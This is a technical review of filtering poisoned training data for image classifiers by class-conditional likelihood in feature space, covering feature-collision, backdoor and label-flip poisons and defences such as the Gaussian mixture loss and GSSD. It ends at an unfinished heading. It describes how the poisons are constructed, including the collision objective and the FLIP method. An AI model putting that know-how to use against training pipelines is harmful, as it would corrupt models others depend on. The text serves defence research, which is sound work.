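# Filtering poisoned training data by class-conditional likelihood in feature space

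## Poisoned training data and the idea of a likelihood test

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds or alters examples in a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model makes errors the attacker has chosen. Each added or altered example is called a poison. Likelihood filtering is one defence. Before training, the defender estimates how probable each example is for its labelled class and discards the improbable ones. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Much of it uses CIFAR-10, a public set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes such as frog, truck and airplane.

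### The defender's situation

Training a large classifier from scratch can take weeks, so practitioners often download a network that someone else has trained and fine-tune it by continuing its training on a smaller dataset for their own task. Sometimes they retrain only the last layer. *Preventing Clean Label Poisoning using Gaussian Mixture Loss* (Yaseen, Aadil and Sargsyan, 2020) illustrates the danger with three characters. Charlie trains a network on a very large dataset and puts the weights online. Bob downloads the network and collects images from the web to fine-tune it. Alice has placed poisoned images among them without Bob's knowledge.

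Bob trusts Charlie's weights, but they could contain a hidden fault. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built such a fault into a classifier of US traffic signs. After they retrained the classifier on Swedish signs, its accuracy still fell by 25% on average when a chosen pattern appeared in the picture. Cleaning Bob's own images would not remove a fault like this.

Alice can poison Bob's training data without access to his computer. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a demonstration that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a web-scale image dataset, by buying expired internet domains to which the dataset still linked. Inspecting the images by hand is not much of a remedy. In another study that *SAGE* cites, 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned images that had subtly altered pixels and correct labels.

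The defender in Han and colleagues' threat model sees only the mixed dataset. He does not know how many poisons it holds, which examples they are, what the attacker wants or which attack produced them. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) assumes a defender who cannot even be sure that an attack took place. He wants the attack to fail, the model to stay accurate and the number of discarded examples to stay small. These aims conflict, because discarding nearly everything would stop Alice but ruin the model. Unlike Bob, Han and colleagues' defender does have a set of 22 CIFAR-10 images that an expert has checked, including two confirmed poisons.

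### Three kinds of poison

A neural network processes an image in layers. The last layer before classification produces a list of numbers called the image's features, written f(x) for an image x. InceptionV3, a widely used image network, computes 2,048 of them. The final layer turns the features into one score per class. Images of the same class tend to get similar features, so each class forms a cluster in feature space. Poisons differ in how they affect an example's position in that space and its label.

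A mislabelled example is an ordinary image with the wrong label, so its features sit in the cluster of its true class. In a crude attack, attackers can use such examples to lower a classifier's overall accuracy. *A BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2022) describes a method meant to stop this attack.

A backdoor example carries a trigger, a pattern chosen by the attacker. Training on such examples teaches the model a backdoor, meaning that it assigns the attacker's target class to any input with the trigger. In one demonstration by Gu and colleagues, a sticker made a classifier classify stop signs as speed-limit signs, while accuracy on clean images dropped by less than 1%. Attackers usually stamp the trigger on images from other classes and relabel them as the target class. In a clean-label attack, they stamp it on images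 that already belong to the target class, sometimes after distorting them so that the trigger is easier to learn than the images' own features.

Sabolić, Grubišić and Šegvić (2024), in *Backdoor Defense through Self-Supervised and Generative Learning*, trained a network on poisoned CIFAR-10 images without labels and plotted the features. Under many backdoor attacks, the trigger barely changed an image's features, so the image stayed near its original class. Under others, including a clean-label attack with strong distortions, the poisoned images fell outside the region of natural images. In both cases, they were far from the clean members of the target class.

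Wrong labels alone can also install a backdoor, so the type of poison does not determine the attacker's goal. FLIP, an attack that Dey and Islam (2026) reproduce in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, changes only labels, so no image in the poisoned training set contains the trigger. The attacker first trains models on a conventionally backdoored dataset and records how their weights change. He then searches for labels for the clean images that would make a new model's weights change in the same way. On CIFAR-10, after 1,500 labels (3% of the total) were changed, the resulting model classified 99.7% of triggered images from the attacked class as the attacker's target class. Its accuracy on clean images fell by about three points.

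### Feature collisions

The remaining kind keeps an honest label and changes the image. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, introduced it. The attacker picks a target image t, which he wants the model to misclassify, and a base image b from the class that he wants the model to output. He then computes a poison p:

p = argmin over x of ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

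The first term measures distance between features, so making it small gives the poison nearly the same features as t. The second term measures distance between pixels and keeps the image close to b. Both can be small at once because f is highly nonlinear. Very different pictures can have almost the same features, and a pattern of pixel changes too faint for a person to notice can move the features a long way. The constant β sets how much weight the attacker gives to keeping the image close to b. In practice, the attacker starts from b and alternates between a step that brings the features closer to those of t and a step back towards b in pixels, sometimes repeating this a thousand times or more.

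Suppose t is a fish and b is a dog. A careful labeller correctly labels p "dog". This is clean-label poisoning, in which each poison carries the label a human would give it. In feature space, however, p is close to the fish. If Bob retrains only the last layer, f stays fixed, and the boundary between the classes has to turn until p falls on the dog side. Because the real fish t is so close to p, it ends up on the dog side too.

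Shafahi and colleagues ran this experiment with InceptionV3 on 1,099 test images of dogs and fish, using one poison for each, and every attack succeeded. The boundary turned by 23 degrees on average, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. They noted that the perfect success rate may not generalise, because the last layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than there were training examples (1,801) and could therefore fit any label on any image, including the poisons.

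Retraining all the layers adjusts f itself, so the single poison's features return to the dog cluster and the network still classifies the target correctly. The attackers then needed about 50 poisons per target, each with a faint overlay of the target image at up to 30% opacity, and even then the attack worked about 60% of the time on a bird-against-dog task. In newer tests by Han and colleagues, which used 500 poisons per trial against a fine-tuned CIFAR-10 classifier with no defence, it succeeded in only 15–35% of trials. Bullseye polytope, a later attack that surrounds the target with poisons in feature space, reached 95–100% under the same conditions.

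### Likelihood and posterior

A collision poison fools the eye, but its features are odd for a dog. To turn "odd" into a number, the defender needs a description of what the features of dogs usually look like, and a probability density provides one: a function that is high where examples are common and low where they are rare. The simplest choice is a Gaussian, the bell curve extended to d dimensions. For a feature vector z it is

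N(z; μ, Σ) = (2π)^(−d/2) |Σ|^(−1/2) exp(−½ (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Here μ is the average feature vector of the class, and the covariance matrix Σ describes how far the class's feature vectors spread around μ in each direction. The density falls exponentially with the squared distance from μ, measured in units of that spread.

With one Gaussian per class, the class-conditional likelihood of an example is p(f(x)|y) = N(f(x); μ_y, Σ_y), the value of class y's density at the example's features. Li and colleagues use a weighted sum of several densities for each class because a class may have more than one typical appearance.

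An ordinary classifier outputs something else, the posterior p(y|f(x)), which is the probability of each class given the features. Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(y|f(x)) = p(f(x)|y) p(y) / Σ_k p(f(x)|k) p(k)

The denominator sums over all the classes, so the posterior depends only on how the classes compare with one another. An example can be very improbable under every class and still have a high posterior for one of them. Suppose there is a single feature and two equally common classes, dogs centred at 2 and fish centred at −2, each with a standard deviation of 1.

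| Feature value | Density for dogs | Density for fish | Posterior for dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (a typical dog) | 0.40 | 0.00013 | 0.9997 |
| −2 (a typical fish) | 0.00013 | 0.40 | 0.0003 |
| 12 (like neither) | 8 × 10⁻²³ | 1 × 10⁻⁴³ | 1 to twenty decimal places |

The input at 12 is ten standard deviations from the nearest class, yet its posterior probability of being a dog is higher than that of the most typical dog. A collision poison labeled "dog" would sit near −2, where the likelihood and the posterior for that class are both low, so either would detect it. Only the likelihood would detect the input at 12, which matters for poisons like the distorted ones that Sabolić and colleagues found outside the region of natural images.

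Real classifiers also have this weakness. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) points out that if all the classes share one Σ, the posterior has exactly the form of a softmax, the standard final step of a classifier. Expanding the exponent of the Gaussian gives a term −½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z, which drives the density towards zero far from the data. This term is the same for every class, so it cancels out of Bayes' rule. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that networks built from piecewise linear units, a common type, almost always give confident answers far from their training data.

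Lee and colleagues compared the two measures on photographs of house numbers shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier. With thresholds that accepted 95% of genuine CIFAR-10 images, the classifier's own confidence rejected 32% of the house numbers, and distance to the nearest class Gaussian rejected 55%. Adjusting each input slightly and using several layers at once raised the distance measure's rejection rate to 96%. House numbers are not poisons, though. To detect a collision, a defender has to measure distance to the labeled class, because the nearest class would be fish, which the poison matches.

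### The filter and its assumption

In 2020, Yaseen and colleagues proposed the likelihood filter for networks pretrained to give each class a Gaussian cluster. The filter keeps an example (x, y) only if p(f(x)|y), the likelihood of its features given its label, exceeds a threshold T. They then fine-tune the network on the remaining examples.

The test assumes that a poison's features are unusual for its labelled class. Li and colleagues state much the same thing as a general fact, and there are decent reasons to believe it for all three kinds of poison. A mislabelled truck has the features of a truck, at least in a network that has not already learned the wrong label. A feature collision puts the poison near another class by construction, in the network whose features the attacker matched. Sabolić and colleagues observed unusual features in backdoor examples, but only for the attacks they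 tried, and an attack designed to keep features typical might not show them.

A survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), appears to contradict this view. It ranks clean-label and collision poisons among the most troublesome because they lie on or near the legitimate data, where simple label checks and outlier filters miss them. The two views are compatible for collision poisons, which lie among legitimate data from the target's class. A search for points far from all the data misses them, but a test against their claimed class may catch them. A clean-label poison that stays inside its own class's cluster is a more serious problem, because its likelihood is high and no threshold will separate it from its neighbours.

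The filter also needs most clean examples to be typical of their class. A dog photographed from an odd angle can have a low likelihood, and the filter will then discard it along with the poisons.

### Measuring a filter

Two measures describe what the filter removes:

- True positive rate: poisons removed, divided by all poisons.
- False positive rate: clean examples removed, divided by all clean examples.

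Because poisons are rare, a filter with a small false positive rate can still discard about as many clean images as there are poisons. If 500 of 50,000 images are poisons, a false positive rate of 1% discards 495 clean images. Papers also define false positives differently. Han and colleagues report false positives of 35–51% for their filter on CIFAR-10, by which they mean the share of removed images that were clean. Those clean images make up between 0.6% and 1.0% of all 49,500 clean images.

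Two more measures describe the model after training. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that it classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of attacked test inputs on which it gives the attacker's chosen output. For a backdoor, the experimenter adds the trigger to test images from outside the target class and measures the share that the model assigns to that class. The baseline rate can be above zero. Dey and Islam found that a model trained on entirely clean labels still classified 6.1% of triggered dog images as cats, compared with 0.1% of triggered truck images as deer. A collision attack has only one target image per trained model, so its success rate is measured over repeated trials. Han and colleagues ran 20 per setting. If none of the 20 succeeds, the 95% confidence upper bound on the attack's true success rate is still 14%.

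Neither pair of measures can replace the other. In one of Han and colleagues' settings, their filter and EPIC, a defence that drops isolated examples during training, both cut attack success to 5%, but EPIC removed about 20,200 images and their filter about 900. Good detection does not guarantee a safe model either. On two of the four class pairs that Dey and Islam tested, Confident Learning ranked the flipped labels better than their audit did, but the model trained on the data it kept had more than twice the attack success rate of the audit's model.

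## The original procedure and its experiment

The filter that Yaseen and colleagues proposed needs the cooperation of whoever trained the network. Charlie has to train it so that each class forms a Gaussian cluster at a known place in feature space. Bob can then check his own images against those clusters:

1. Charlie trains the network on clean data with the large-margin Gaussian mixture loss. Besides the network's weights, this training produces a mean feature vector μ_k for each class k.
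2. Bob downloads the network and collects a fine-tuning set, which contains Alice's poisons.
3. Bob runs each image through the network and keeps the example (x, y) only if p(f(x)|y) > T.
4. Bob fine-tunes the network on the examples he kept.

The check takes only one pass through the network per image. But Bob needs a mean for every label in his dataset, so the procedure covers only classes that Charlie's network was trained on. For a new class, Bob would have to estimate the mean from his own images, some of which may be poisons.

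### The large-margin Gaussian mixture loss

In *Rethinking Feature Distribution for Loss Functions in Image Classification*, Wan, Zhong and colleagues (2018) designed the loss to make classifiers more accurate and help them recognise abnormal inputs, not to counter poisoning.

A loss is the quantity that training tries to make small. Most classifiers minimise −log p(y|f(x)), which is small when the network gives the correct class a high posterior probability. They compute the posterior with a softmax, which does not determine how the features of each class are distributed. Wan and colleagues instead assume that the features follow a Gaussian mixture with one Gaussian per class, and they compute the posterior from that mixture with Bayes' rule. Let d_k be half the squared distance from an example's features to the mean of class k, measured in units of the class's spread:

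d_k = ½ (f(x) − μ_k)ᵀ Σ_k⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_k)

If the classes are equally common and share one covariance matrix, the constants in the Gaussian formula cancel, and the classification term for an example with label y is

L_cls = −log [ exp(−d_y) / Σ_k exp(−d_k) ]

This term is small when the example is much closer to its own class mean than to any other. Training adjusts the network and the means together.

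To get a margin, Wan and colleagues multiply d_y by 1 + α wherever it appears in this formula, where α is zero or a small positive number. An example then counts as closest to its own class only if d_k > (1 + α)d_y for every other class k. Suppose two class means lie 10 units apart, each class has a standard deviation of 1, and an example sits on the line between the means. With α = 0, the example has to be within 5 units of its own mean. With α = 1, it has to be within about 4.1 units, so training opens a gap between the classes. A larger α also makes the loss harder to minimise, particularly with many classes. Wan and colleagues used α = 1 for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, 0.3 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for ImageNet, which has a thousand classes.

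The classification term alone does not produce compact clusters, because it depends only on the posterior, which can be high far from every mean. Wan and colleagues therefore add a likelihood term, the negative log of the class-conditional likelihood:

L = L_cls + λ L_lkd, where L_lkd = −log N(f(x); μ_y, Σ_y)

The derivative of L shows how the two terms share the work. With every Σ_k set to the identity matrix, the derivative with respect to the features is

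[(1 − q_y)(1 + α) + λ] (f(x) − μ_y) − Σ_{k≠y} q_k (f(x) − μ_k)

where q_k is the posterior for class k, computed with the margin. Training moves the features in the opposite direction, towards μ_y and away from the other means. Early on, q_y is small and the classification term does most of the pulling. Once the network classifies the example confidently, q_y is close to 1, the other q_k are close to 0, and only λ(f(x) − μ_y) is left. Wan and colleagues set λ to 0.1, so this weak pull towards the class mean matters mainly late in training.

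The learned features need not follow a Gaussian distribution. With the identity covariance, the likelihood term is smallest when every example lies on its class mean, and the loss does not enforce a standard deviation of 1. Still, when Wan and colleagues plotted two-dimensional features of MNIST digits, the clusters roughly followed the assumed mixture.

### From a likelihood to a distance

With identity covariance and D features, the log of the class-conditional likelihood is

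log p(f(x)|y) = −½ ‖f(x) − μ_y‖² − (D/2) log 2π

The last part is the same for every example. The condition p(f(x)|y) > T therefore holds exactly when

‖f(x) − μ_y‖ < r, where r = √(−2 log T − D log 2π)

Bob's filter keeps an example only if its features lie within a distance r of the mean of its claimed class. The density threshold T must be lower than (2π)^(−D/2), the height of the Gaussian at its centre, or the filter discards everything.

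With two features, if clean features had a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, a share e^(−r²/2) of them would fall outside the ball. A threshold of T = 0.0016 gives a radius of about 3.03, so it would discard 1% of the clean examples. The real share may differ, because training may have squeezed the clusters more tightly or left some examples far out. To estimate it, Bob would have to measure how far known clean examples lie from their means.

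Working with the distance also avoids numerical underflow. In a network with 2,048 features, an example drawn from such a Gaussian typically lies about 45 units from the mean, where the density is around 10⁻¹²⁶², too small for a computer's ordinary number format.

The reduction is exact only for the identity covariance. In their training formula, Wan and colleagues gave each class a separate variance for each feature, which turns the balls into ellipsoids. They avoided full covariance matrices because learning them can produce a matrix with no inverse. When they used likelihood to recognise abnormal inputs, they went back to the identity covariance.

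### The experiment

Yaseen and colleagues used MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and CIFAR-10. For each dataset, the training set served as Charlie's data and the test set as Bob's. They trained two networks per dataset, one with the ordinary softmax loss and one with the Gaussian loss. For the attack, they drew 100 random pairs of a base image and a target image and made one feature-collision poison from each pair, with up to 1,000 iterations per poison. The number of poisons was about 1% of the 10,000 images in the test set. For MNIST, they gave the network only two features, so each image became a point on a plane.

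Some of these choices make filtering easier than it would be in practice. Bob's clean images come from the same source as Charlie's, so they should be about as typical of their classes as new images can be. If Bob instead collected photographs from the web for a different purpose, they could lie farther from Charlie's means, and the filter would then discard more of them.

The experiment also used only two features, which are easy to plot but limit how well the network can represent the digits. In Wan and colleagues' own MNIST tests with the Gaussian loss, a network with two features misclassified 1.17% of test images, and one with 100 features misclassified 0.39%. How well clusters separate poisons in two dimensions is weak evidence of how well they would do so in a network with hundreds or thousands of features.

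### Visible artefacts

The poisons that Yaseen and colleagues built against the Gaussian network had visible artefacts. This would be a useful side effect of the loss, since a person checking the images might notice them. The artefacts may arise because the loss makes classes compact and keeps them apart, so the attacker has to change an image more to move its features to the target.

The artefacts also depend on β, the constant that sets how closely a poison must resemble its base image. Yaseen and colleagues set β to 0.008. At that value, the attack accepts up to 125 extra units of squared pixel distance to remove one unit of squared feature distance. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is equivalent to turning 125 of an MNIST image's 784 pixels from black to white. A larger β would have kept the poisons closer to their base images, perhaps with a worse match in feature space. The right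 value also varies between networks, because the same β gives the feature term more weight in a network whose features lie farther apart. Because the artefacts come from one attack at one setting, they do not establish that every attack on a Gaussian network must leave marks.

### Likelihoods on MNIST

On MNIST, Yaseen and colleagues plotted histograms of the likelihoods and an ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold T varies. In both plots, the likelihood distinguished poisons from clean images. They report these results only as plots, without a table of poisons removed and clean images lost.

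Feature collisions should separate well if the attack's optimisation worked. A poison whose optimisation stalled halfway would be harder to catch, but it might also do less harm.

Wan and colleagues' experiment with adversarial examples gives a rough idea of the numbers. An adversarial example is a test image that an attacker has altered slightly so that a finished network misclassifies it. They altered all 10,000 MNIST test images by shifting each pixel a fixed amount in the direction that raised the loss, then tried to tell the altered images from the originals by thresholding a score. The network had 100 features. They reported the equal error rate, found at the threshold where the share of altered images accepted equals the share of originals rejected:

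| Training loss | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| Softmax | 37.7% |
| Softmax plus a penalty on distance from the class mean | 10.2% |
| Large-margin Gaussian mixture | 3.1% |

The penalty in the middle row is the same as the likelihood term with identity covariance, apart from a constant, so the gap between the last two rows suggests that using the same distance for classification and the penalty helps. The softmax network has no Gaussians, so its score was the raw output for the predicted class.

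Wan and colleagues also tried an attack that moved each image's features towards the centre of a chosen wrong class. The equal error rate rose only to 4.3%.

If a poison filter had an error rate of 3.1% on both poisons and clean images, it would remove about 97 of the 100 poisons in a set like Yaseen and colleagues' and discard about 310 of the 10,000 clean images, or roughly three clean images per poison removed. This is only an illustration, because Wan and colleagues measured the distance to the network's predicted class, while the poison filter uses the claimed label.

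### CIFAR-10

Yaseen and colleagues note in a figure caption that their CIFAR-10 model did not converge, meaning that training failed to settle on a good solution. The clusters the filter depends on may never have formed properly, so the CIFAR-10 results cannot show whether the filter works on photographs.

The loss itself does not seem to be the obstacle. Wan and colleagues trained three networks with it on CIFAR-10, each for 300 passes through the data, and all three beat the softmax versions:

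| Network depth | Test error with softmax | Test error with the Gaussian loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20 layers | 8.75% | 7.21% |
| 56 layers | 6.97% | 5.61% |
| 110 layers | 6.43% | 4.96% |

Wan, Chen and colleagues presented a later version of the loss in *Shaping Deep Feature Space towards Gaussian Mixture for Visual Classification* (2020). They warn that λ should be small, because otherwise the features can collapse to a single point when training starts. Unlike the 2018 version, their likelihood term penalises an example's distance to the means of all classes, not just its own. It is unclear whether this kind of collapse caused Yaseen and colleagues' failure.

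The 2020 version also produced usable features on CIFAR-10. Its designers scored test images with a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump of probability on each training example, whereas the filter uses one Gaussian per class. For adversarial examples made by the pixel-shifting method, the area under the ROC curve was 99.3%, compared with 71.2% for a softmax network scored the same way. This area is the probability that a random clean image scores higher than a random altered one. The result is encouraging for a filter on photographs, but the altered images were not poisons and nobody trained a model on them.

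The attack on CIFAR-10 may also have been weak. Shafahi and colleagues used 1,000 iterations per poison for InceptionV3 but 12,000 for their CIFAR-10 network, so Yaseen and colleagues' limit of 1,000 could have left their poisons some distance from the targets.

### The missing final measurements

Yaseen and colleagues claim in their abstract that the Gaussian loss substantially reduces the effectiveness of clean-label poisoning. Their evidence is the artefacts and the separation of likelihoods, both of which concern the poisons before step 4. The procedure aims to produce a safe network after that step, but the paper reports neither the clean accuracy nor the attack success rate of a network that Bob has fine-tuned on the filtered data, though they say their code is online.

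To measure the filter's effect, one would fine-tune the network on the full poisoned set and again on the filtered set, then compare how often each version misclassifies the targets. The unfiltered run is needed because the poisons may not work in the first place, in which case Bob's network could classify all 100 targets correctly after filtering with little help from the filter. When Shafahi and colleagues retrained all layers, a single poison failed without any filter, and here each target has only one poison. In a later benchmark of poisoning attacks, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues tested feature collisions on CIFAR-10 networks adapted from pretrained ones. The attack succeeded in 22% of trials when the attacker knew the network and in 7% otherwise.

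The attack can still succeed after 97 of the 100 poisons are removed. If Bob retrains only the last layer, a single poison can make the model misclassify its target, as happened in Shafahi and colleagues' test on dogs and fish. Each poison has a different target image, so removing 97 does not protect the targets of the other three.

A third fine-tuning run, on clean data alone, would show how much the filter reduces accuracy. The filter removes atypical images, and a network may need some of them to learn the full range of a class.

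The procedure also assumes that Charlie's data are clean, and the experiment does not test what happens if they are not. During Charlie's training, the likelihood term pulls every example, poisoned or not, towards the mean of its claimed label. If Alice had poisoned Charlie's data, the network could have learned to place the poisons inside the clusters that Bob uses for his check. Similar poisons in Bob's data could then have a high likelihood and pass the filter.

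## Choosing the features

If Bob has no network trained on clean data, he could train a classifier on his own images and look for poisons in its feature space. But that training set includes Alice's poisons, so their labels would help shape the features.

### Features learned from poisoned labels

An ordinary classifier gives class k the score w_k · f(x), where w_k is that class's list of weights in the last layer. Training lowers −log q_y, where q_y is the posterior of the claimed label y. The derivative of this loss with respect to the features is

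Σ_k q_k w_k − w_y

Training moves the features in the opposite direction, towards w_y and away from the weights of other classes with a high posterior. The true class does not appear in the formula, so training pulls a truck labelled "deer" towards the deer weights just as it pulls a real deer. The pull fades only when the network confidently classifies the truck as a deer. By then the truck's features may lie among those of real deer, where a density test for the class "deer" would not flag them. The test is circular because it checks labels using features that were fitted to those labels.

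Dey and Islam measured how much the choice of features matters. They flipped 3% of CIFAR-10's labels with the FLIP attack and ran the same checks on features from four networks. One was ResNet-32, a small classifier, trained on the poisoned labels. Two were versions of DINOv2, a public image network trained without labels, whose weights they left unchanged. The last was ResNet-32 trained on the correct labels. A defender would not have that network, but it shows how well the checks could work.

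Their neighbour check scores an example by the share of its nearest neighbours that carry a different label. Their class-mean check is closer to a likelihood filter. It compares an example's features with the mean of its claimed class and with the best-matching mean of any class. When the features and means all have length 1, the score is

max_c f(x)·μ_c − f(x)·μ_y = ½‖f(x) − μ_y‖² − min_c ½‖f(x) − μ_c‖²

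With one identity-covariance Gaussian per class, this quantity is the log of the ratio of the highest likelihood under any class to the likelihood under the claimed label. The class means are computed using the poisoned labels, so Dey and Islam drop the 20% of each class farthest from its mean and recompute the means.

The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for attacks on two pairs of classes. A value of 1 means every poison ranks above every clean example, and a random ranking would score about 0.03.

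| Source of the features | Neighbour check, truck to deer | Neighbour check, dog to cat | Class-mean check, truck to deer | Class-mean check, dog to cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, poisoned labels | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| DINOv2, smaller version | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| DINOv2, larger version | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| ResNet-32, correct labels | 0.97 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

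On the dog-to-cat attack, both checks perform close to chance with features from the poisoned classifier. The same network, trained on the same images with correct labels, gives the best features of all (last row), so the poor result is not because classifier features are unsuitable for this job.

To catch 90% of the poisons with the smaller DINOv2, the class-mean check discards 69 clean images (0.1% of all clean images) on the truck-to-deer attack and 2,082 (4.3%) on the dog-to-cat attack. Dey and Islam also tried ranking examples by the poisoned classifier's loss, which requires nothing extra once the classifier exists. Catching 90% of the poisons that way discards 14,382 clean images on the truck-to-deer attack and 29,393 on the dog-to-cat attack.

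Better features did not always stop the attack. Dey and Islam filtered the data with the smaller DINOv2 model, using a threshold that a defender could set in practice, and trained new classifiers on the remaining data. Attack success fell from 99.7% to 0.2% for the truck-to-deer attack, but only from 94.7% to 24.3% for the dog-to-cat attack.

A network trained on wrong labels can still help find ordinary labelling errors. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) takes features from such a network, reduces their noise and fits a Gaussian model to find the outliers, and reports that this works even where the classifier's predictions are unreliable. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead tracks the network's uncertainty during training, which falls steadily for correctly labelled images and stays relatively high for mislabelled ones.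 But an attacker, unlike a careless annotator, chooses errors that teach the network a consistent pattern, so success with ordinary errors may not carry over to poisons.

Some detectors need the poisoned network's features. Activation clustering looks for two groups of features within each class and ignores how well an example fits its label. On the dog-to-cat attack, Dey and Islam measured an area under the ROC curve of 0.903 within the target class when it used the poisoned classifier's features, and 0.122, far worse than chance, when it used DINOv2's. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) reports a similar failure when a defender trains only the last layer on top of a fixed network. Detectors that had relied on training the whole network could no longer separate poisons from clean examples, even with 1,000 known clean images. Replacing the features therefore suits tests that compare an example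 with its label, as a likelihood filter does, but can ruin tests that look for traces of the attack.

### Where cleaner features can come from

Charlie can supply **a network trained on trusted data**, with or without the Gaussian mixture loss. The results for ResNet-32 with correct labels suggest that this can work very well when the trusted data cover the same classes as Bob's. These results are optimistic, because that network had trained on the images being tested. Someone also has to check the trusted data, which is expensive. If the trusted data cover different classes, the features may not separate Bob's classes well enough for an odd label to stand out.

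**Self-supervised features.** Bob can instead train a network on his own images without the labels, so a flipped label has no influence on the training. SimCLR, a common method, makes two altered copies of each image by randomly cropping, flipping and recolouring it. It then trains the network to give the two copies similar features and to give copies of different images dissimilar ones.

*Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) describes an earlier defence that relied on the same idea. It was meant to give similar-looking images similar features, so that a truck image with a trigger would have features close to those of other trucks, whatever its label. The defence performed about as well with two other self-supervised methods, MoCo-V2 and BYOL, as it did with SimCLR.

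The method takes computing time, and Bob's fine-tuning set may be too small to train good features from scratch. Alice's altered images also remain in the training data after Bob sets the labels aside. Tejankar et al. (2023), in *Defending Against Patch Based Backdoor Attacks on Self Supervised Learning*, point out that training on unchecked, unlabelled images leaves self-supervised networks open to backdoors. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, designed such an attack with a trigger that people cannot see.

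Bob can get his features from a public pretrained encoder, a network that turns an input into features without assigning it to a class. Examples include DINOv2 and CLIP, which was trained on images paired with captions. He can download the encoder and run his images through it once. In Dey and Islam's tests, the smaller DINOv2 processed all of CIFAR-10's training images in under five minutes, about 8% of the time needed to train one classifier.

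The encoder has to suit the images. DINOv2 learned from web photographs that resemble CIFAR-10, and a classifier that only compares an image's DINOv2 features with those of labelled neighbours gets 96.3% of CIFAR-10 images right. Dey and Islam warn that useful neighbourhoods may not form for medical scans, satellite pictures or industrial inspection images. Li, Zheng and colleagues found their method particularly effective with CLIP and tested it on four medical datasets, which is somewhat encouraging. But they were looking for labelling errors and followed the network through training, so their results do not show that fixed CLIP features are enough to catch an attack.

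A test built on a good encoder can still perform poorly. *TraceGuard* (2026) evaluates the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its caption, for finding poisons in image-text data. For four attacks, the score caught no more than 13% of the successful poisons at a false positive rate of 5%.

An independent encoder can also hide feature collisions. Alice makes the features of her altered dog picture match those of a fish in one particular network. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that collisions transfer poorly between networks, so in another encoder the picture may still have the features of a dog. Those features agree with its label, so the filter would keep it, and the poison could then work when Bob fine-tunes the network Alice targeted. To catch this kind of poison, Bob should examine the features of the network he is going to fine-tune, even if he also uses another encoder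 to look for wrong labels.

### GSSD

Sabolić and colleagues built a complete defence on self-supervised features in 2024. They call it GSSD, short for generative self-supervised defence. It needs no clean examples, but it assumes that all the poisons carry the same label, the target class. It works as follows:

1. Train a network with SimCLR on all the images, ignoring the labels.
2. For each class, fit a density to the features of the images that carry its label. The density model is a normalizing flow, a learned reversible transformation of a Gaussian.
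3. Use the densities to identify the target class.
4. Rank that class's examples by how suspicious they are, and split them into examples to keep, relabel and ignore. Keep every example from the other classes.
5. Train a classifier on the kept examples, then fine-tune it briefly on the relabelled ones.

Self-supervision stops the labels from influencing the features, but the poisons are still present in step 2, where their labels affect the density. If 10% of CIFAR-10 is poisoned by relabelling, the target class contains 5,000 poisons and 5,000 clean images, so half the examples used to fit its density are poisons.

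GSSD uses this contamination. If the poisons stay near their original classes, which the GSSD paper calls non-disruptive poisoning, the target class's density spreads over trucks, dogs and other images that do not belong to it. GSSD therefore computes the average log-density that each class's model assigns to all examples labelled as other classes, and flags a class whose average is too high.

In disruptive poisoning, where the poisons lie far from all the clean data, only the target class's model is fitted to them, so every other model gives them a density near zero. For each example, GSSD takes the highest density under any class other than the one it is labeled with. It plots these values as a histogram for each class, uses a dip in the histogram to separate the outliers, and flags the class if outliers make up a large enough share of it.

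Which kind occurs depends on the data as well as the attack. On CIFAR-10, a 2-by-2-pixel trigger left the images near their original classes. On a 30-class subset of ImageNet, a 32-by-32-pixel logo used in the same type of attack was disruptive.

Once GSSD has identified the target class, it scores each example by the density ratio, which is the likelihood under the claimed label divided by the highest likelihood under any other class:

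| Example labelled as the target class | Likelihood under its label | Highest likelihood under another class | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | High | Low | High |
| Poison near its original class | Moderate | High | Low |
| Poison far from all clean data | Fairly high, because the model learned from such poisons | Almost zero | Very high |

A filter that only dropped low-likelihood examples would tend to keep the poisons in the last row, so GSSD has to determine the kind of poisoning before it ranks the examples.

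The preprint is inconsistent about the direction of two threshold comparisons, which matters for reimplementing the method. Sabolić and colleagues first write that a class is disruptively poisoned if its share of outliers exceeds a threshold, and later that the share must be below it. Their tests support the first version. When distorted poisons made up 0.65% of CIFAR-10, or 6.5% of the target class, GSSD found the class with thresholds of 1% and 5% but missed it with 10% and 20%.

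The formula for the final suspicion score also appears to be reversed. A high score is meant to indicate a poison, but the formula uses the density ratio for non-disruptive poisoning, where poisons have a low ratio, and its inverse for disruptive poisoning, where they have a high one. The reasoning about densities leads to the opposite rule. Readers can check the public code to see which rule produced the results.

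### What GSSD discards

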